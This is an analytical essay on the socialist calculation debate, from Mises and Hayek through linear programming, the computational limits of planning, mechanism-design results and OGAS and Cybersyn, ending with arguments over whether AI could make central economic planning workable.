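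This makes a plan consistent, but not necessarily good. If steel can also be made with less coal and more labour, the planner can't use Leontief's equation to choose between the two methods. Mises had asked how a planner could make such a choice, and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way. In the late 1930s, a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines. His method, now called linear programming, finds the plan that scores highest on a chosen measure without using more of anything than is available.

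An economy has 100,000 tonnes of steel and 7 million hours of labour, and makes cars and boats. A car takes 2 tonnes and 100 hours, and a boat takes 1 tonne and 100 hours. The planners value a car at 5 points and a boat at 3. The best plan is 30,000 cars and 40,000 boats, which uses all the steel and labour and scores 270,000 points.

With one more tonne of steel, the planners could make one more car and one fewer boat. That needs no extra labour and gains 5 − 3 = 2 points, so the shadow price of a tonne of steel is 2 points. With 100 more hours of labour, they could make two more boats and one fewer car. That needs no extra steel and gains 6 − 5 = 1 point. A tonne of steel is therefore worth 200 hours of labour.

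The planners can now choose between the tunnel and the long way round. The tunnel saves 4,000 tonnes of steel, worth 8,000 points, but takes 400,000 more hours of labour, worth 4,000 points, so they should dig it. They have compared steel with labour in a single unit, although nobody owns or trades either. Mises partly allowed this kind of calculation, since a shadow price measures what people lose when one unit of a resource is withdrawn. It also fixes the fault he found in labour accounting, because a scarce raw material has its own price.

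So Mises was wrong if he meant that costs can't be compared at all without private ownership. But the proof assumes that the planners know how much steel and labour there is and every method of using them, and that managers report truthfully and follow the plan. It also assumes that each car needs the same inputs whether the factory makes ten or ten thousand, and that nothing important changes before the plan is finished. With that last assumption, the economy is close to the unchanging one that Mises had exempted from his argument.

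The planners also had to decide what cars and boats are worth. If they value a boat at 4 points instead of 3, the best plan is still 30,000 cars and 40,000 boats, but a tonne of steel is now worth only 1 point and 100 hours of labour are worth 3. The steel that the tunnel saves is then worth 4,000 points and the extra labour it needs is worth 12,000, so the railway should now go round the hill instead of through it. Hayek's complaint that a full plan needs a ranking of everything people want therefore applies to every shadow price in the plan.

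### Is computing the obstacle?

In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market looked old-fashioned by comparison. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell made a more careful case in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They wanted to plan millions of products in physical units and calculate the labour that went into each. Shops would sell goods at whatever price cleared the shelves, and planners would make more of anything that sold for more than its labour content. Cockshott and Cottrell estimated that a supercomputer of the time could balance such a plan in minutes.

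The estimate depends on most products having few direct inputs. The standard textbook method of solving Leontief's equation for *n* products takes roughly *n*³ steps, which for ten million products is 10²¹. At a billion steps a second, that would take over 30,000 years. But a loaf of bread has only a few dozen direct inputs, such as flour, yeast and electricity, so nearly every entry in its column of the table is zero. If each product has 100 inputs, one round of the coal-and-steel method takes a billion steps, and fifty rounds take 50 seconds on the same machine. If each round removes at least a fifth of the remaining error, fifty rounds reduce the error to at most about 1/70,000 of its original size, which is accurate enough.

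Andreas Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI has proved that multiplying two full tables of *n* rows and columns takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. For ten million products, that would still be about 100,000 times as many steps as the fifty rounds that skip the zeros.

This part was also easy in smaller experiments. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) reports that ordinary hardware can plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final ones. Samothrakis would recalculate the plan every night, after factories and citizens had sent in the day's figures. He lets input needs vary with the scale of production, so a factory would be asked how much milk it needs for one pound of cheese, then for two, then for three. He would keep the market and use the plan to supply necessities such as food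 and electricity, where he thinks people's wants are similar enough to predict.

The best-known sceptical answer is *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the American statistician Cosma Shalizi. He considers Kantorovich's problem of finding the best plan, rather than Leontief's problem of finding one whose inputs and outputs balance. Under the best guarantee he could find for linear programming, computing time grows roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of variables, so a thousand times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as long.

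The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, by the economist Alec Nove's count. A good program in 2012 could handle that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With only a thousand locations, there would be 12 billion variables, and the calculation would take about a thousand years. Computing only the shadow prices, and leaving the quantities to managers, would be no quicker by any method Shalizi knew of. Accepting a rougher answer would save little time.

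This part of his case is dated. The guarantee covers the hardest problems of a given size, but economic plans are full of zeros that a program can skip. In each round, newer methods mostly just multiply by the non-zero entries, as in the coal-and-steel example, though the number of rounds they need is harder to predict. Shalizi did look for parts of the economy that planners could solve separately, but he found none because every industry draws on the same pool of labour. He noted that if planners ignored those links and gave each part to its own computer, the computers would behave much like competing firms.

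His other objections don't depend on the speed of computers. Linear programming assumes that half the output takes half the inputs, but a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much with ten passengers as with a hundred, and a steelworks costs a lot of money before it makes any steel. Without that assumption the problem is generally far harder, and there may be no reliable way to find the best plan. Markets handle such industries badly too, and often end up with a monopoly.

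Shalizi also asks, as Hayek did, who would decide what all the goods are worth. Citizens could vote on a summary, but officials would fill in the rest, influenced by their own preferences. Planners would still need to hear from users about what had gone wrong, and he knows of no substitute for seeing what sells. He criticizes markets too, saying they put the whims of the rich before the needs of the poor.

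Even if Cockshott and Cottrell are right that the calculation takes minutes, they haven't necessarily answered Hayek. They show that a computer can work out what a plan requires once somebody has chosen the final goods and the methods of production. Choosing the best methods takes more computing, though probably much less than Shalizi feared. Computing power no longer looks like the main obstacle. It is harder to get correct figures for the calculation, many of which Hayek thought existed only as know-how in people's heads.

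### OGAS and Cybersyn

Two governments considered using computer networks to run their economies long before the machines were fast enough. In 1962, the Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov began promoting a national network, later known as OGAS. Thousands of local computer centres would collect data from factories and pass it through regional centres to Moscow. The most ambitious version would have replaced money with electronic accounts. Shalizi quotes a passage from Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty* in which a rival economist calculates that the necessary program would take a hundred million years to run. The real scheme failed for other reasons. Ministries didn't want to share their data or give up control of their own computers, and in 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full network. The ministries then built separate systems, many of which could not exchange data.

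Chile's Project Cybersyn was more modest and never tried to calculate a plan for the whole economy. Salvador Allende's government had nationalised hundreds of firms, and in 1971 it hired the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run them. Factories sent a few daily figures to Santiago by telex, and a computer program looked for unusual changes. When it found one, the factory's managers had time to fix the problem before anyone higher up heard about it.

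Chile's Project Cybersyn was most useful during a strike in October 1972, when officials relied mainly on its telex network and made little use of its computer. Lorry owners were striking against the government, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the network, which carried about two thousand messages a day, to find out which roads were open and where supplies were running low, and to direct the lorries that were still working. It helped the government keep food and fuel moving, but the strike ended only after President Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The armed forces overthrew him in September 1973 and abandoned the project.

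The strike shows that fast communication can help a government manage a shortage and outlast people who refuse to work for it. It provides no evidence on whether planners can choose well between two ways of making steel.

### A simulation the planner won

A direct comparison of planning with a market would be more informative. Fernández Salguero (2026) attempted one by computer in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*. His program simulates economies with 150 industries, where a planner and a market of 140 firms separately try to meet the same demand. The planner sees demand with a small error and uses Leontief's equation to set output. In the market, firms adjust their production and prices respond to shortages over ten rounds. The program then scores both systems on eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, poor quality and corruption.

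The planner's average loss in the first ten economies was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market. The planner also did better in all of a hundred further economies, under every weighting of the eleven losses tested. In a simulated fuel and transport crisis, the planner left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 per cent for the market.

Fernández Salguero then explains why this is not evidence that planning works better. The program assigns firms to industries at random, and in a typical economy 61 of the 150 industries get no firm. No new firm can enter them, however high the price rises, although Hayek thought that newcomers who see an opening are the main force that makes markets work. The planner, by contrast, sets a target for every industry without having to pay for new factories.

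Other rules help the planner too. It is instructed to protect essential goods, which carry extra weight in the scoring, while the market has no reserves or emergency purchasing. The program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero before the simulation begins, and no crisis can change that. The scoring also compares consumers' demand with the planner's total output, including what other industries would use up. In the coal-and-steel example, that would count 100 tonnes of coal as available to households when only 50 are. Firms have an unrealistic advantage as well, because they never have to buy inputs from one another, but it isn't large enough to change the result.

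Most of these faults could be fixed. Fernández Salguero suggests giving both systems the same technology, letting firms enter and fail, and making the planner pay for new capacity. Another fault is closer to what Mises and Hayek were arguing about. Apart from demand, the program already contains nearly everything the planner needs, including each industry's true inputs and capacity and the quality its customers require. The planner even receives a slightly blurred version of each region's "hidden" local information. Real planners would have to get all of this from the people who have it.

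## The knowledge that planners lack

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek began by granting that if somebody knew everything relevant about what people want and what resources exist, the problem of finding the best plan would be "purely one of logic". But he thought nobody could ever know all this, because the facts are scattered among millions of people.

Many of these facts are ordinary. A committee of experts may well have the best scientific knowledge, but a shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing which houses are for sale this week. Most people know something like this about their own work, such as which machine is idle on Fridays. Hayek thought putting an idle machine to use was as valuable to society as knowing a better technique.

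Officials usually have to collect such facts as statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. A figure of 2,000 tonnes of potatoes in store doesn't show that half will rot by Friday. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". That person knows the condition of the potatoes, but he also needs to know enough about the rest of the economy to fit his decisions in with everyone else's.

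### What a tin user learns

In Hayek's tin example, users learn from the price that tin has become scarcer. He stressed that they don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

Suppose three firms each use 100 tonnes of tin a year at £10,000 a tonne, and then a third of the supply disappears. The cannery could replace tin with other materials for £12,000 per tonne of tin saved. The same change would cost the bronze foundry £19,000 a tonne and the solder maker £40,000. As the firms compete for the remaining 200 tonnes, the price rises past £12,000, the cannery switches, and the other two use as much tin as before. The replacement materials cost £1.2 million. An official who knew only the size of the shortage might cut every firm's tin by a third, and the replacements would then cost about £2.4 million.

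| Person | What they learn | What they don't need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cannery manager | Tin now costs more than the alternative | Why tin is scarce, or who else wants it |
| Foundry manager | Tin costs more but is still worth buying | That the cannery has switched |
| Miner abroad | Tin sells for more | Which mine closed, if any did |
| Maker of aluminium window frames | Aluminium costs more | Anything about tin |

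The cannery now buys aluminium, which affects the window-frame maker. He may use more plastic instead, which affects other people in turn. Hayek followed the effect through the substitutes for tin and "the substitutes of these substitutes". Nobody surveys the whole market, but each person sees a small part of it that overlaps with the parts others see.

A planner who had all three firms' figures could also give the cut to the cannery. Hayek accepted that a single mind with all the information could conceivably find the market's solution, and thought it would need a numerical index of each resource's importance, much like Kantorovich's shadow prices. He objected to economists who thought this settled the question. Joseph Schumpeter had argued that consumers who value finished goods thereby value the materials in them. Hayek replied that a material's value also depends on how much of it there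 is, and that nobody knows all these facts at once. Karadimas (2023) points out in *The Epistemic Impossibility of Economic Calculation* that this makes central knowledge impossible in practice but not in principle.

### Four claims about knowledge

Whether technology could change that depends on what kind of knowledge planners lack. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) separates several conditions that Hayek's essay conflates, including that knowledge is scattered, that it is often tacit, and that circumstances keep changing. In later work, Hayek added that some knowledge doesn't exist until people trade and compete.

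Scattered knowledge is the easiest kind for a planner to deal with. If the cannery's manager knows that switching would cost £12,000, he can send the figure to a ministry. A large enough network could in principle collect such figures from every firm, provided that managers are honest and know what to report. Knowing what to report is hard, because a firm could report endless facts about itself, and which of them matter depends on events elsewhere. Before the tin shortage, no manager would have thought to mention a spare drum of the lacquer that aluminium cans need, so the ministry would have to go back and ask once the shortage began.

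Knowledge that goes out of date is mainly a problem of speed. Hayek thought that new economic problems arise only when something changes, and that planners underestimated how often that happens. National totals look steady from month to month only because people constantly adjust, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. Faster machines help directly with this, just as they would shorten the delays in Lange's scheme. Somebody still has to notice and report a failed delivery, but markets have that delay too.

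Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on, however fast the means of communication. As the Hungarian-British scientist Michael Polanyi said in 1966, we can know more than we can tell. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. Written instructions alone were never enough, and every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Longer reports would not have helped much. Recordings of skilled people at work might help, since a machine can sometimes learn a skill from examples even when nobody can explain it.

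A planner doesn't always need workers' tacit knowledge. He can allot flour to a bakery without knowing how the baker judges dough, so long as he knows roughly how much bread the baker will make. Tacit knowledge is a bigger obstacle when it concerns what is worth making, as when a shop's buyer senses that a fashion is over. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) goes further, arguing that people don't fully know what they want until they have to choose within a limited budget, so surveys can't reveal it however powerful computers become. This is plausible, but people in a planned economy can have limited budgets too. If they spend their wages freely, as Lange wanted, planners can learn from what they buy.

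No machine can collect knowledge that doesn't exist yet. In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek compared competition to a sporting contest, which would be pointless if everyone knew the result in advance. Competing firms find out what is worth making and how cheaply it can be made. Israel Kirzner, in *Competition and Entrepreneurship* (1973), distinguished between gaps in knowledge that people are aware of and gaps they haven't noticed. A planner can pay for research into the first kind, but he can't order a search for something nobody has thought of. Kirzner believed that the chance of profit makes people notice such things. Don Lavoie argued in *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985) that Lange's board could not reproduce this process, because market prices result from rivalry between firms whose plans conflict.

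Planners can still experiment, as Barone said his ministry would have to. In the 1970s the US Air Force paid two companies to build rival fighters, flew them both, and chose the one that became the F-16. But somebody has to approve each attempt, which is the weakness Hayek found in Lange's scheme. Suppose every source of money has a 2 per cent chance of backing a strange idea. An inventor who can ask only one ministry will probably get nothing, but if he can ask a hundred independent investors, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Most strange ideas fail, so the investors will also waste more money. The planner could set up a hundred independent funds, but he would then give up control over much of the country's investment.

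Of the four claims, this one is the strongest objection to planning and the hardest to test. Hayek admitted in 1968 that nobody can measure how well competition discovers things in a particular case, because nobody knows what there was to find.

### Neither system has all the knowledge

Planning does not need perfect information, and no economy has ever had it. A planner who orders slightly too many shoes wastes some leather, but the plan can still work. Planning should be judged by whether its mistakes cost more than the market's.

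Karadimas holds planners to a higher standard. He argues that they know local circumstances only through statistics and models, while people on the spot observe them directly, so every central calculation leaves something out. That is true, but the head office of a supermarket chain also relies on statistics and models, and supermarkets still make a profit. Karadimas also thinks that prices leave out local knowledge. Ova, a critic of planning, concedes that markets only approximate the best allocation and that nobody in them sees the whole problem.

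Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in 1980 why prices can't contain everything that traders could find out. Suppose anybody can pay for a survey that shows how much tin is left in a mine. If the market price already reflected the result, nobody would buy the survey, because they could infer the result from the price for free. But if nobody bought it, the price would not reflect the result, and the survey would be worth buying. So the price has to reveal some of the information but not all of it. In their model, when some traders buy the information and others don't,

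Var(*u* | *P*) / Var(*u* | *θ*) = *e*^(2*ac*)

where *u* is what the asset turns out to be worth, *P* is its price, *θ* is what the survey reveals, *c* is the cost of the survey, and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. The top line is the uncertainty (variance) left for somebody who sees only the price, and the bottom line is what is left for somebody who has bought the survey. If *ac* is 0.05, the first is about 11 per cent larger than the second. The gap disappears only if the survey is free.

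A planner could pay for one survey of a mine and publish it, while competing traders might each pay for the same survey. The planner might do better in that respect, but he would first have to realise that the mine was worth surveying.

Some prices are poor guides to scarcity even when nobody interferes with them. Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss showed this for loans in 1981. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers have safe projects that turn £100 into £120, and the other half have risky projects that turn £100 into £130 eight times out of ten and otherwise lose everything. The bank can't tell them apart. Both groups will borrow at up to 20 per cent interest, and at that rate the bank gets back £108 on average for each £100 it lends. At any higher rate the safe borrowers drop out, and even at 30 per cent, the most the risky ones could pay, the bank gets back only £104. So if it can't lend to everyone,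 it will keep the rate at 20 per cent and turn people away, although the risky borrowers among them would pay more. In *Whither Socialism?* (1994) Stiglitz argued that economists had overestimated both markets and Lange's market socialism because their standard model relied too heavily on prices.

Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi (2017) accept Hayek's view that prices convey information but deny that it supports leaving markets alone. Traders try to infer from prices what other people know. When the price of tin rises, a cannery uses less of it, but a speculator may guess that somebody has inside knowledge and buy tin. The price then rises further and attracts more speculators, although tin is no scarcer.

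Official prices can mislead people for longer than market prices. The International Tin Council, an intergovernmental body, spent years buying tin to keep its price up. Canners switched to other materials, while countries outside the agreement, such as Brazil, mined more tin despite the surplus. In October 1985 the Council ran out of money, and the price fell by about half. This supports Hayek's remark that prices communicate information less well as they become more rigid.

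Some knowledge never affects prices. Gogoll gives the example of a software developer who knows that a system keeps personal data for 72 hours after a user deletes it. The developer may see this as a technical detail, and the user, who would care, has no way to find out. A central planner would probably miss it too.

### How much people have to communicate

Since neither system is perfect, economists and computer scientists have tried to compare how much communication each needs. Leonid Hurwicz began this work in 1960. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), he defined a mechanism as a system in which people send messages to one another or to a "message center", and a fixed rule turns those messages into an outcome.

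In the simplest version, each person *i* knows only her own circumstances, *eᵢ*. Somebody proposes a message *m* from a set *M*, and everyone checks it against what they know. If they all accept it, the rule *h* gives the outcome *h*(*m*). For a market, *m* is a list of prices and trades, and a person accepts it if she can't afford any trade she would like better. The dimension of *M*, which is the number of separate figures in *m*, measures how much people have to communicate.

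In an economy of *N* people and *L* goods, the market's message contains *N*(*L* − 1) numbers, or 69,900 for Pareto's 100 people and 700 goods. Describing people's wants in full would take far more. Even if each person could have at most one of each good, she would have to rank 2⁷⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 211 digits.

Hurwicz, and later Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, showed that no mechanism can reach an efficient result in such an economy with a smaller message. Their proofs assume that goods are divisible, that people like variety, and that nobody's consumption harms anyone else. They also have to rule out tricks such as packing 12 and 34 into one number, 1324. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, found that the result holds under some definitions of size, including the one he considers best, but fails under others. The result also applies only to checking an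 answer, not to finding one. Once somebody proposes the right prices, people can confirm them with few numbers, but in Scarf's example the search for those prices cycles forever.

Pricing each good separately may not produce the best result when goods come in whole units and people want them in combination. Suppose one firm would pay £10,000 for two adjoining workshops but nothing for one alone, and another firm would pay £6,000 for either but needs only one. The best result is for the first firm to have both. But each workshop must cost at least £6,000 to deter the second firm, and the first firm won't pay £12,000. The owner needs a separate price for the pair, such as £9,000.

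Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any communication that finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it, even if everybody is honest. With *L* different items, every combination may need its own price, which means 2^*L* − 1 prices, or over a billion for 30 items. With two bidders and 40 items, guaranteeing a better result than selling everything as one lot takes about 138 billion bits, which a typist would need 164 years to enter.

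Mises was therefore right that an efficient plan needs prices, at least in this broad sense, but these prices, like Kantorovich's shadow prices, don't have to come from trade between owners. The result is just as discouraging for ordinary markets, because they usually have only one price per item. When the items are identical, an exact answer still requires up to *L* numbers, but Nisan and Segal show that a close approximation needs only about log *L* bits.

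Hayek asked whether it was easier to send everyone's knowledge to a central authority or to give individuals the extra facts they need. Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013), in *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, treated this as a choice between one round of reports and several. Suppose there are a million people and a million flats, and each person would be happy with any flat on a private list. In a single round, everyone sends the centre a short message, and the centre allots the flats. People don't know which flats others want, so far too many may name the same ones. Ignoring constant factors, the centre can guarantee housing for only about a thousandth of the people it could house with full information.

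More rounds help a great deal. If people see which flats are in demand and can then name others, *k* rounds guarantee roughly 1/*n*^(1/(*k*+1)) of the best possible result, where *n* is the number of people. For a million people, that is a hundredth after two rounds and a tenth after five. An auction that raises the prices of contested flats gets within any chosen percentage of the best result, in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

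The centre's task in the flats example is easier than it looks, because a modern ministry could simply ask for all the full lists. Each is a million yes-or-no answers, or 125 kilobytes, and a million of them would fit on a cheap disk. But when people value combinations of items, the length of a full report can grow exponentially with the number of items. With 10,000 items, no single round of manageable reports can guarantee much more than a tenth of the best total value, again ignoring constant factors. Going back and forth can guarantee half, though it may take a great many rounds. The number of rounds still grows far more slowly with the number of items than the length of a full report does.

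### Planners can ask more than once

These results support communicating over several rounds, but the proofs don't rely on private ownership. A ministry that owned every flat could hold the same auction with ration points. Dobzinski and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they set aside Lange's kind of planning because it can essentially simulate a market. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) likewise treats an auctioneer as a central body that gathers scattered information through sealed or rising bids.

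The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that, under the revelation principle, people could achieve any outcome of a mechanism by reporting their private information directly, under rules that give them no reason to lie. This seems to favour central planning, but the principle ignores the length of the reports, which would be hopelessly long in Nisan and Segal's examples. The Academy also describes a result that supports Hayek. When buyers and sellers both post bids, prices reflect more of their private information as the number of traders grows.

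Decisions made on the spot can also go badly wrong if nobody combines the local knowledge. *Approximating Optimal Welfare in Complementary Allocation under Decentralized Information* (Essaidi, 2026) considers agencies that each supply one thing, such as housing or medical care, to people who benefit only when all their needs are met. Suppose each of ten agencies can fully supply 5 per cent of the population. Half the population lack just one thing, with 5 per cent lacking each, and the other half lack all ten. A central planner who knew what everyone lacked would send each agency to the people who lack only what it supplies, and half the population would have all they need. An agency acting alone can't tell those people from the ones who lack everything. Even with the best possible rules, the agencies together do only as much good as fully helping 9 per cent of the population.

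The agencies could avoid the whole loss in this example if each sent the centre a yes or no for every person. In harder cases the guarantee is much weaker. When the best possible result is to help half the population, the guarantee is about a tenth of that result. The model assumes that the agencies are honest and that the centre knows how common each combination of needs is. It shows that brief reports to a centre can sometimes coordinate local knowledge, as Hayek expected prices to do. This doesn't count against Hayek, who also thought local knowledge was useless without some way to coordinate it.

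All these models take the list of goods and people's wants as given. Nobody in them invents a new kind of flat or notices that an empty warehouse would make good ones. They address the problem of scattered knowledge, and a planner can overcome much of that problem by repeatedly asking questions. They don't address Hayek's 1968 claim, which provides the best case for private ownership, because an owner can try an idea that every official has rejected.

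### An attempt to prove Mises right

Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues aim to show by pure logic that the planner's problem has no general solution. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026), they rewrite Mises's theory of human action as formal axioms about people, actions, ends, things and times. From these they derive results such as the existence of opportunity cost, which means that choosing one thing involves giving up another. The law of diminishing marginal utility, that each extra unit of a good goes to a less urgent use, requires five further assumptions that Mises left unstated.

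They also checked the system in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean confirmed several of the theorems and showed that the basic axioms don't contradict one another, because a simple imaginary world satisfies them all. In that world Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, gathers food, builds a net and a boat, and goes fishing. The check doesn't show that real people fit the axioms. One axiom, for instance, requires everyone to rank the ends they are choosing between with no ties.

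Komendarczyk and colleagues use the name CALC for the question of whether an economy has any feasible allocation that meets a given target. They haven't yet proved anything about it. Their current axioms don't include production, exchange or money, and their Lean file doesn't cover CALC. They plan to prove that no algorithm can answer the question for every economy their theory allows. The proof would construct an economy that imitates any given computer program, then use Alan Turing's 1936 result that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop.

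Even a complete proof would have little bearing on whether a real country could plan. It would show that no single method works for every imaginable economy, including ones built to behave like computer programs and run for ever. A real planner has one economy, limited resources and perhaps five years. If he has a finite number of plans to choose from, a computer could in principle check them all, although it might take longer than the age of the universe. A market that a computer could simulate would be no better at solving CALC.

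The second result they announce is closer to what Mises said. They argue that without prices, their formal language can't express the claim that one allocation is better for society than another, because it can't distinguish between two people in identical positions. Adding prices would make such claims possible. But adding votes or a planner's own ranking would presumably do so too, and Lange's board could supply the prices without private owners.

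## Whether AI can supply what planners do not know

Asking more questions would not give a planner the skills people can't put into words or the ideas nobody has tried yet. AI might help with both, since it can learn from examples and suggest things to try. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give the most exact account of how this could shift control towards the centre. They ask who should own a business once a machine can learn what only the people on the spot used to know.

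### Who should own the cafés

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The three first agree who will own the premises and ovens. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully describe, such as finding out what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value, which pays each the average of what they would add across every order in which the group could form. People receive only part of what their own effort earns, so they tend to do too little. The best ownership arrangement draws out the most valuable effort.

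Ownership matters because it affects what people could earn if the others stopped working with them. A manager who owns her café can keep running it alone. If headquarters owns it, she can't, so she has less reason to study local tastes.

The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which the value of a manager's extra effort rises when headquarters can direct both cafés together. If λ is 1, joint direction adds nothing. Local autonomy, α, is the share of her effort's value that she could still get without headquarters, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

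Let the value of a little more effort by a manager, working with headquarters and only her own café, be 1. If headquarters owns both cafés, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is λ/6. If she owns her café, it is 1/6 + α/2. She therefore has more reason to work hard under central ownership when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also invests more when it owns the cafés, so central ownership yields more in total whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so joint direction has to make a manager's effort at least 60 per cent more valuable.

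Suppose a café is worthless without knowledge that only its manager has and can't pass on. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, it can't do anything useful with one unless that café's manager is working with it. Owning both then gives headquarters no stronger reason to invest, while the managers lose their reason to work hard. In this case local ownership always yields more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

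AI weakens the argument by making local knowledge transferable. Firms can turn old paperwork into data that a machine can search. A machine can learn a skill from recordings of experts at work, and it can find patterns, such as signs of fraud, that no person would have noticed. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its tills. Some firms centralised decisions long before modern AI. Debbi Fields, co-founder of the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". In the 1980s a computer system at the chain's head office sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

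Headquarters also has to be able to use all this knowledge. Suppose there are *N* cafés and it can process information about only *K* of them at a time, so that only those *K* benefit from coordination. If the managers are all alike, central ownership yields more when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, the threshold depends heavily on *K*.

| Cafés that headquarters can handle (*K*) | Coordination gain that is enough (λ) |
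|---|---|
| 10 | about 12 |
| 25 | about 4.8 |
| 50 | about 2.4 |
| 100 | about 1.2 |

If a headquarters can keep track of only ten of its hundred cafés, it would have to make a manager's effort twelve times as valuable, which is hardly plausible. If AI lets it keep track of all hundred, it would have to make that effort only about a fifth more valuable, even if the cafés themselves stay the same.

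Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose headquarters can handle 25 cafés and coordination triples the value of effort. The condition fails because 3 is less than 4.8, but central ownership might still yield more if headquarters' own investment, perhaps in a brand, matters enough. So a low λ doesn't prove that local ownership is better, which the model proves only for knowledge that can't be transferred.

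AI can also spread knowledge outwards from the centre. If it gives a café owner as much knowledge about buying coffee as a chain's head office has, the owner has less need of the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility but still expect the centre to gain wherever businesses depend heavily on one another.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why some decisions would stay local. In 2025 people were still better than machines at folding laundry, reading faces, and dealing with rare cases or unusual tastes, though they expect these advantages to shrink. Even if machines made every decision, a rover on Mars could not wait for instructions from Earth, and machines would still face events that no contract had foreseen. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent times. The law can also prevent centralization, regardless of efficiency, by blocking mergers, restricting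 the pooling of personal data or requiring a human judge.

### From a chain of cafés to a country

The model is about firms, and it assumes several things that a national planner would not have, including the value of what the cafés produce. A real chain knows that value because customers choose to pay, and it knows its costs because it buys flour and ovens at prices set in outside markets. If one authority owned every mill, bakery and café, it would have no such prices to use. The model therefore does not answer Mises's question, and a planner would still need shadow prices or something like them.

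A chain that misjudges its customers loses money and may go bankrupt, which frees its premises for somebody else. Its managers can also leave for a rival. In the model, a manager under central ownership has nothing to fall back on, which is an exaggeration for a café manager in London but would be accurate in a country with one employer. The model's three parties also choose their form of ownership together before they start, and pick the one that gives them the most to share, but most people who have lived under central planning never had that choice.

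The model also leaves out deceit and the abuse of power. In it, once knowledge can be transferred, headquarters receives it accurately and in full, and uses it only to run cafés. A government that knew as much about every citizen as Walmart knows about its shoppers could use that information to abuse its power.

The economist Saifedean Ammous holds that the amount of knowledge is not the obstacle to planning a country's economy, according to Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026). He says Amazon plans successfully for hundreds of millions of people while socialism failed in tiny Estonia, and he attributes the difference to property rights, which let Amazon calculate. He is right that a company's size shows little about whether a country could plan. Estonia is a poor test, though, because it was part of the Soviet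 Union and Moscow made most of the important decisions.

### The case for an AI planner

Martin Sandbu thinks AI can go beyond anything a chain store does. In a *Financial Times* article excerpted by INDEP, he says AI could become the "handmaid of the socialist planned economy", a system he thinks was never realistic until now. In Streetwise Professor's summary of the rest of his case, AI could collect prices from vast numbers of transactions and infer what people want and what things cost to make. Later it could do without prices, by predicting "who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost". His evidence includes algorithms that already guess people's tastes uncannily well.

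His case is stronger than the claim that AI would calculate faster, because it addresses a problem that ordinary reporting cannot solve. No cannery manager would think to report a spare drum of lacquer before tin ran short, but an AI with access to stock records could search every warehouse in the country for lacquer on the day the mine closed.

Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, made a similar prediction in 2016. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) quotes him as saying that big data may let people "find the invisible hand of the market" and so achieve a planned economy at last. He added that it would be unlike the Soviet one. Ma spoke of both making the market smarter and replacing it, but these are different projects, because a firm that forecasts demand better than its rivals still competes with them.

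*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a more democratic version of AI planning. It objects to markets because they respond to ability to pay and to wants that advertising has shaped. Very capable AI might remove the computing limit on planning, and could then offer the public a choice of policies that all stay within environmental limits. This fits the proposal that parliament should vote on complete drafts of a plan, and has the same weakness, since whoever controls the AI would choose which drafts to offer.

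Earlier hopes that computers would make central planning work came to nothing. According to an IMF article (2025), Lange expected computers to replace the market and Khrushchev built a rival to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow, but the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off. This history is a reason for caution about AI, but it is weak evidence about what AI can do, because the Soviet government never built the full network that Glushkov wanted, and no computer of the time could read a letter of complaint.

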